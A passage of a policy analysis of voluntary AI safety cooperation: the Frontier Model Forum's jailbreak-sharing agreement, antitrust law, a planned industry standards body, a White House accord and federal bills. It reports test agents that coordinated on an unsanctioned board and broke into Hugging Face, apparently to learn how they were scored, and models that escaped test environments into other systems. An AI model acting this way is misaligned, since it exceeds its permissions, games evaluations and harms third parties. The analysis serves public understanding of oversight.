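- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement's scope is deliberately narrow. Everyday harms such as bias or fraud seem to fall outside it, because companies can deal with them through existing channels. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope connects teams working on the same problem and spares them a lot of irrelevant material.

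The agreement also requires recipients to use the information only for safety or security. It permits nine uses: detecting threats, training models to be safer, planning for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding and fixing the recipient's own security gaps.

The rule against using shared information to plan products is sensible but hard to enforce. A company that learns that a rival's new model can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks also learns how advanced that model is, and its staff can't forget this when they plan their own products. The problem is smaller for jailbreaks, which reveal little about a company's commercial plans.

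The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not publicly explained how. Outsiders don't know whether the Forum removes the sender's name, who can search old material, or what happens to a member that misuses what it receives. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were public.

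### How a warning would travel

The published rules show roughly how the scheme would handle a newly found weakness, though the Forum has not described a real case step by step. Suppose a tester at one company finds that its model refuses to answer a dangerous chemistry question but answers it when it is disguised in a certain way. Her team confirms that the trick works reliably. The company may share it under the agreement because it is a vulnerability.

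The company would probably start on its own fix and strip its findings of anything that identified customers or unreleased products. It could then send a description of the trick, perhaps with examples, through the Forum's confidential channel to safety teams at the other five companies. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a trick that works on one often works on others.

A team at a second company tries the trick on its own models. If it works too, the team can train the models on artificial examples of such disguised questions, add a filter that recognises them, and check whether any customers have already used the trick. It can also add the trick to the tests that later models must pass. The agreement permits all of this, but would not let the second company use the warning in a sales pitch against the first.

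The first company has to decide when to send its warning. Waiting until it has fixed its own model leaves the others exposed for longer, but if it sends the warning at once, five rivals learn how to defeat a safeguard that millions of people rely on. It may also send nothing, and the other members might never find out.

Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published research on several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The companies were making those findings public anyway. The agreement lets members share details that would be too dangerous to publish.

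### What the agreement leaves out

The Forum's descriptions of the agreement mention no ratings of members, no inspections, no penalty for a member that shares nothing and no duty to disclose accidents. If a company's model got out of its control during an internal test, the company could tell the others under the heading of autonomy or stay silent. In nuclear power, by contrast, visiting evaluators from other utilities look for safety problems themselves.

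A member could therefore free-ride by reading every warning and sending none. With only six members, the others would probably notice and might share less in return. But they would struggle to prove that a silent company was hiding something, since it might have found nothing to report. The problem will grow if the Forum admits more companies, as it plans to.

The other gap is that the six members do not include any Chinese developer or SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum asks applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record on safety and are willing to contribute. These conditions reduce the risk of adverse selection, but they may also keep warnings from a capable company with a poor safety record, which needs them most.

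### The first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions on how models should respond to requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

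These claims are plausible, because a safety team can use a collection of working jailbreaks immediately. But outsiders can check almost none of them. The Forum has not said how many warnings members sent, how many members sent any, how quickly recipients acted or which weaknesses they fixed. It could publish some of these figures without helping attackers. NASA publishes a monthly count of its aviation reports without revealing who sent them.

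The best outside evidence concerns a threat to the companies' business as well as to safety. In April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more powerful one, against its owner's terms of service. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, argues in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that this is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. His argument is reasonable, but the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were safe. The report shows that rivals will share information when their commercial interests align, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would share a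 finding that embarrassed them.

Later updates are sparse. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it said it was exploring ways to share with governments. In June Meserole told a House subcommittee that the Forum still had six members and that all of them were party to the agreement. In September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* page listed no new members, no government partner and no further report on information sharing. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. But each channel links only one company to the government, so a warning sent that way doesn't necessarily reach other companies.

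### Sharing and the duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum wants any legal duty to report kept narrow, and it warns lawmakers not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger such a duty. It told a government workshop in May 2026 that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The warning makes sense when telling other companies would itself create a duty to report. It is a poor reason to excuse a company from reporting a serious event just because it also told the Forum. If the law requires a company to report the theft of a model, the theft creates the duty, whether or not the company has warned its rivals. Lawmakers could protect candour more narrowly by barring regulators from using what a company shares through the Forum as evidence against that company. The American aviation regulator accepts a similar limit on its use of voluntary reports and still requires airlines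 to file compulsory ones.

Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. He also asked for guidance on what companies may tell each other under export-control and antitrust law. Antitrust has since become the main subject of legal dispute about cooperation between AI developers.

### What antitrust law allows

American law allows some cooperation between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

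Felstead applies these rules to AI safety. He analyzes pauses using four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, developers stop work on a type of model when one developer finds a dangerous capability.

| What the companies do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports or test one another's models for safety | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
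| Tell one another their planned prices or release dates | Risky even without a formal agreement, because it helps rivals to coordinate |
| Pause separately, each by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | Considerable risk that a court treats it as illegal in itself |
| Each promise a shared auditor to pause if a rival's model fails | Also risky, but independent, objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
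| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

The Forum's agreement mostly belongs in the first row. However, passing information through a third party doesn't by itself make the exchange lawful. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, points to the Justice Department's case against Agri Stats, which ran an information exchange for meat producers. The department alleged that the exchange helped them raise prices and cut output, and the case was settled. The case is a good reason for the Forum to keep release dates and prices out of its channel.

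Pauses are harder because companies agree to stop together, which makes a pause useful for safety but also makes it look like a cartel. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on, so it wants them to promise to stop too. But that promise makes customers wait longer for better products than they would under competition. Agreeing to hold back a finished model until a certain date raises the same problem.

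In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement, which a court might see as a restriction on output. The charter is too vague to tell whether this will ever happen.

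### Does the law actually deter anyone?

According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, antitrust fears are a central reason AI developers do not work together to reduce security risks or to take enough time to vet new models. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation.

People on this side of the debate often cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared antitrust scrutiny if they went further, and the International Center for Law & Economics repeated the point to the antitrust agencies. Neither cites a statement from the companies giving this as the reason. Both companies also had an obvious commercial motive to keep unreleased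 models away from a direct competitor.

Felstead himself accepts that genuine safety work would not clearly break the law. The Forum's six members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without an exemption, so the law evidently has not stopped the simplest kind of sharing. The case for changing the law is stronger for joint tests of unreleased models, and strongest for pauses.

### Proposals to change the law

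One of Felstead's four options is for Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government under it risk paying only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. Many joint safety tests probably qualify already, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, including pauses. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

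Congress could instead copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would suit the Forum's work well, but political support for the 2015 law is uncertain. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to hold up a long-term renewal.

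The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Their 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" in which they would presume cooperation to be lawful, for example where the companies together held no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified, so new guidelines would need a zone designed for safety work. Companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. Neither guidelines nor such a reply would stop a customer from suing.

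In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit strengthens the companies' argument for legal protection. But it concerns an alleged slowdown, and is not evidence that sharing jailbreaks is legally risky.

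### The case against special protection

Some critics think companies do not need an antitrust exemption. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed a bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to keep competitors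 out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The suspicion is reasonable about pauses. If the leading companies could agree when to stop, they could also choose moments that suited them, such as when a smaller rival was catching up and they wanted to save money. An outsider would struggle to tell a safety pause from a commercial one, because the companies would hold most of the evidence about the danger. Still, a company could sincerely ask for both regulation and an exemption. If it fears its rivals' recklessness, it might want a law and, until Congress passes one, permission to make an agreement.

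The objection is much weaker when applied to an exemption for technical warnings. A description of a jailbreak does not help companies raise prices or delay products, and a court could tell it apart from a sales plan. Lawmakers could protect such warnings without deciding whether to trust companies to coordinate pauses.

### Bills and guidance by late 2026

Bills in Congress have not always separated information sharing from joint delay. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have exempted both sharing information on AI security risks and joint strategies that reduce those risks through delay.

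In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, companies would have to raise the bill's exemption as a defence in court and prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them, and the bill would not protect price-fixing or market allocation. A company would still face the cost of a lawsuit but have a much better chance of winning. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. PolicyRisk lists no roll-call vote on the Senate bill.

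The agencies have moved slowly. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement and asked for views on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They later extended the deadline for comments to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for specific guidance on AI safety and security. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to clarify it.

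New guidelines may be easier to obtain than an exemption. Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines when he was a commissioner, so his doubts about special protection for AI companies may not extend to general advice on lawful cooperation. Clear advice would also help the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning by September 2026 (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Rivals that write rules together face more antitrust risk than those that exchange warnings.

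## The planned AI standards body and the laws advancing beside it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated these agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR, an independent evaluator, then conducted a limited, voluntary investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Other developers also score their agents on tests, so they could use that finding.

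Several jurisdictions already required AI companies to report incidents, but the public did not learn of this incident, or of several others that summer, through those laws. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had hacked.

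California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because it fell below the state's reporting threshold. As enacted in 2025, the state's law mostly covers events in which someone dies or is injured, or in which a catastrophic risk becomes real. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. A serious break-in at another company can fall outside all of these categories. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had nonetheless sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

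OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require outside investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share the lessons. An authority can therefore receive a report while other companies learn nothing from it, much as United's 1974 warning about Dulles reached the regulator but not TWA's pilots.

Some of the most useful information may have existed before the break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. A law that requires reporting only after an incident would not have covered those concerns.

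### GovAI's remedies

GovAI would require companies to report near misses as well as harmful events, so that more incidents come to light. The requirement would also cover models during training, testing and use inside the company. A law that covered only released models would miss the case of the Hugging Face agents and other recent cases, which all happened during tests. Anthropic, for example, reported four occasions on which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

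GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Companies would have to preserve specified data so investigators could reconstruct what an agent did. GovAI also wants more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents, because a company that finds an intruder in its network may not know that it is an AI agent, let alone whose. After an investigation, the developer would have to plan how to fix the failure, someone would check that the developer had fixed it, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. INPO already follows up its recommendations to nuclear plants in this way.

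The proposal on near misses conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's position, which would leave the reporting of most near misses voluntary. The summer's incidents weaken the Forum's case. Companies disclosed some of them voluntarily, but they chose what to tell and when, and outsiders cannot know what they left out. Still, the Forum is right that a very broad duty to report could overwhelm a regulator, because developers run agents through huge numbers of tasks and many of the agents' odd actions are harmless. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, even if it does no damage.

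GovAI also proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give limited immunity to companies that report early and candidly. Unlike pilots who get immunity by reporting voluntarily through NASA's system, AI companies would be protected for at least some reports that the law required anyway. Lawmakers might reasonably limit the protection to companies that report sooner, or disclose more, than the law requires.

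### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies on 12 September to coordinate on testing and auditing.

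OpenAI traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who published a proposal on 14 July. Thomas (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, dates his own earlier proposal to April and notes that Google published a similar one in June. All three are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

FINRA is stronger than most voluntary schemes in other industries. It and its predecessors have relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate possible violations and discipline or expel members, as the Cato Institute (2026) explains. Brokers fund it, and federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions. A firm that thinks a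 rule is unfair can therefore complain to an agency that FINRA's members do not control.

Hassabis wanted something similar for AI. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body he proposed would test the most powerful models before their public release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He thought it would need a lot of money, mostly from the industry, to hire world-class experts and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. He also wanted the federal government to supervise it.

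The three companies at first wanted that supervision too. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of what happened next and attributes the order's failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against the industry's own standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

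By late September the companies were going ahead without the government. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In early December there was still no public sign of a launch.

The Authority would have four main tasks:

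- support outside tests of models before companies release them
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center already runs some tests, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

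The plan reported in September was weaker than both Hassabis's proposal and FINRA:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Securities and Exchange Commission | Federal supervision | None |
| Checks on members | Inspects firms and investigates violations | Tests models before release | Supports outside tests; may or may not run its own |
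| Power over members | Can discipline and expel them | Could slow the industry if necessary | Not yet specified |

The companies may add some of these powers before the launch, but they can't give themselves a government supervisor. Without one, a member that dislikes a ruling can simply leave, whereas a utility that leaves INPO still has to answer to the nuclear regulator.

The working group also discussed who might lead the Authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was among the possible scientific advisers. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Well-known outsiders could give the Authority some independence from its founders. But few people know enough to check frontier models, so the Authority could end up taking advice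 from the same experts who investigate its members.

### The charge of a cartel and other objections

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, complained about who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would serve.

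Gomez worries more about access to the market than about antitrust law. The Authority would set the criteria for which models need an evaluation. If it set them badly, a small company might have to pay for expensive tests that the Authority's founders could easily afford, or customers might avoid any model that the Authority had not approved. Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have little say in the standards.

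At first the burden would fall mostly on the founders. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could later cover any of their models that became capable enough. Narrow coverage would make the Authority less threatening to small competitors but also less useful for safety, since models from developers outside it can cause accidents too.

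Government supervision would best answer Gomez's objection, because an agency that reviewed the Authority's rules could strike down any that protected its founders from competition. The companies lost that option when the draft executive order failed. They could partly make up for the lack of supervision by giving smaller developers seats on the board and publishing the reasons for each standard, but the founders would decide whether to do so.

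Other critics doubt that companies will police themselves at all. Stan notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation "not enough for AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups argued in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. The signatories included Public Citizen, which had sued the nuclear regulator decades earlier for relying on INPO.

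Someone who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation. The Authority's founders already belong to the Forum, which also aims to develop safety standards. The Authority would deserve the criticism if it only published more guidance. To add something, it would have to do what the Forum does not, such as certifying auditors or checking whether members keep their promises.

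The best argument for the Authority is that a law may take years, and somebody has to work out the details in the meantime. A statute can require an outside audit, but an auditor still needs to know what to examine and what counts as failure. If companies try out answers first, lawmakers can adopt those that work. Even if the strictest proposal in Congress passed quickly, most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment, which would be July 2028 for a law enacted in January 2027.

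This argument supports temporary standards, but it is a much weaker reason to delay a law. Lawmakers could start on a bill while the Authority drafted its standards, then require companies to follow the useful ones. They would need to be able to change the standards later, or the founders' first attempt might become permanent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a few days after news of the Authority's plans, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a different voluntary agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The agreement includes xAI, which has stayed outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft.

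Mascellino describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This includes checking that they do not hack into other systems, evidently in response to the summer's incidents. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

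Under the accord, an AI company's directors should routinely hear from the auditor. This is an advantage over a system in which the evaluator reports only to the chief executive, as INPO did for years at Peach Bottom. The auditor's findings do not have to be shared with the public or other developers, though the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. It adds that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor,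 thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

The White House has since tightened one part. In early December its SI Force ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The deadline makes it easier to see who has kept the promise. But the Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist by then, so companies could have to choose auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifies a person to audit a frontier model, and they might favour lenient ones.

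An earlier arrangement seems to have had more force than the accord. In August, leading companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). That month, ARI (2026) stated in a policy blueprint that the administration was regularly preventing the release of models on unspecified grounds. A company that needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, whatever its legal rights. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally.

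### The bills in Congress

By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much a company must prove before it releases a model:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
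|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a company needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

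The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could be such a third party if a similar break-in happened after the law took effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

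Independent testers are central to the other two bills, so the Authority's work on certifying auditors could become important if either passed. Congress would then have to decide whether to accept the industry's certificates or have the new regulator issue its own. The nuclear regulator chose to accept INPO's accreditation of training, but by then INPO had been evaluating plants for years, a record the Authority would not have.

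### Whether voluntary action has changed the law

Voluntary measures have not prevented state laws on frontier AI, but have probably shaped them. California, New York and Illinois all passed such laws after the leading companies made their 2023 commitments to the White House. ARI describes all three as laws on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, two years before California's law, and other developers followed. As with chemical safety rules in the 1990s, the states required every covered company to do what some had already begun doing.

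It is hard to blame the September accord for Congress's failure to pass an AI law. By 17 September, before the accord existed, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump had long resisted new rules on AI, and on the day he signed the accord he said that he would "never stifle" AI's growth. His praise for self-policing gave him another argument against regulation, but he would probably have opposed it anyway. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation and quotes the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that consensus had been "elusive".

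The bills also became stricter after the companies made their promises. The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would have created uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version left stronger state laws in place, and two tougher bills had joined it. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules. The most likely explanation is that the summer's incidents alarmed lawmakers more than the accord reassured them. The bills might have been even tougher without the accord, but there is no way to check.

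The July version of the FRONTIER Act already required independent audits and incident reports, so the accord did not introduce the idea of outside audits. The companies may have copied the bill, or the accord and the bill may both have drawn on ideas that experts had discussed for years.

The August review framework is a better candidate for a voluntary scheme that shaped a federal bill. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. But the government developed that framework, so the example shows how officials can test a rule informally before Congress considers it, and is weaker evidence of what companies do on their own initiative.

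Delay is most plausible inside the White House. Its draft executive order, which would have created a regulator with public authority, stalled before the companies decided to go ahead alone, so the Authority did not cause it to fail. If 李's account is right, though, the White House has since made further action depend on the companies agreeing first. Officials would then have a reason to wait for as long as the companies negotiate, even if all three sincerely want a regulator. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but neither gave a date.

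Companies also try to shape the law directly, and the bills they draft are better evidence of what they want than their public statements. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would require outside evaluations but let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and never let the department set standards for evaluators or model safety.

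Hashim thinks Anthropic is putting its business before its stated concern for safety. A more sympathetic reading is possible, because Anthropic had reason to fear an administration that was blocking models on secret criteria, and a court would have to give reasons. The draft also had good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Whatever the motive, the draft would make weak rules hard to strengthen, because only Congress could change them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

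## Which features of the older schemes carry over to AI

People who hold up the older schemes as a model for AI developers are making an argument with three premises:

- The schemes made their industries safer.
- They did so through features that we can identify, such as peer pressure or protection for people who report.
- Frontier developers already have those features or could build them.

If all three are true, similar schemes would probably make frontier AI safer too.

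Simpson and colleagues make the argument most directly. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. The lessons support the claims that the schemes worked and that particular features made them work. The paper's five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators also depend on the claim that AI can have the same features. It was published in January 2025, when AI companies had barely begun this kind of collaboration. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information two months later.

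### Choosing the successful cases

Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where they thought consortia had worked well. This is a sensible way to find good practices, but it leaves out the disappointing schemes, so it is a poor way to estimate how often voluntary schemes work. They would have drawn gloomier lessons from offshore drilling or the first decade of Responsible Care.

The wider literature may have a similar bias. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. It finds that those on domestic safety regulation are quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. But the review excluded works that made no explicit recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. It may therefore have missed works concluding that nuclear history holds no useful lessons for AI developers.

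Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software, that it develops unusually fast, and that outsiders find it hard to verify what a developer is doing. They add that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that countries do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Many of these critics are thinking of weapons and treaties. The last two objections barely apply to a comparison with INPO, because utilities ran the plants it inspected and its work did not depend on agreement between governments. The speed of AI development and the difficulty of verification are problems for any comparison.

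Hatz also relays warnings that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise, that the record may be biased, and that one case proves little. Researchers have about half a dozen voluntary safety schemes to compare, but these differ in at least nine ways that might matter, so researchers can't work out the effect of each feature. Narrower comparisons help a little. For example, the offshore near-miss system copied aviation's but left out protection from penalties, and far fewer workers use it.

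*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests using a simulation to test features such as independent evaluation and information sharing. Modellers can change one feature at a time, but the results depend on their assumptions about how companies behave.

Hatz thinks comparing nuclear technology with AI is useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show when a successful nuclear policy would fail in AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), on governing AI models in use, finds aviation most informative on incident reporting and treats no historical model as a complete template. Both points are good reasons to test each feature separately.

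### Would one developer's disaster stop the others?

Nuclear utilities inspected one another because an accident at one plant could close the rest. Trout expects AI developers to be in the same position. He argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, and might shrink the industry so much that people lost the benefits of AI for a generation. Consumers can compare how reliable chatbots are from day to day, but even business customers struggle to judge the risk of a rare disaster, so they can't easily reward the developer that does most to prevent one.

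There are also reasons to doubt that a disaster at one AI developer would hurt the others. American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to the economy and national security, and Trout accepts that this makes a government rescue after a disaster more likely. Developers that expect a rescue have less to fear from a careless rival. They might even gain its customers, which a utility in another state could not have done after Three Mile Island.

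The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of how one AI developer's incident affects the others. California sued only OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, but the bills then before Congress would bind every frontier developer. The other companies therefore shared some of the political consequences but none of the legal ones. Nobody died, so the incident is weak evidence of what would follow a catastrophe.

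Shared fate can also lead firms to hide problems together. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. The companies settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI developers would have the same motive if a lawsuit began to expose practices they all shared.

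Trout sees no reason why AI developers can't organise before a disaster, and the Forum shows that they can at least start. But the older schemes all followed fatal accidents or a meltdown, so none is a precedent for companies accepting demanding inspections before a disaster.

### Few members, and newcomers

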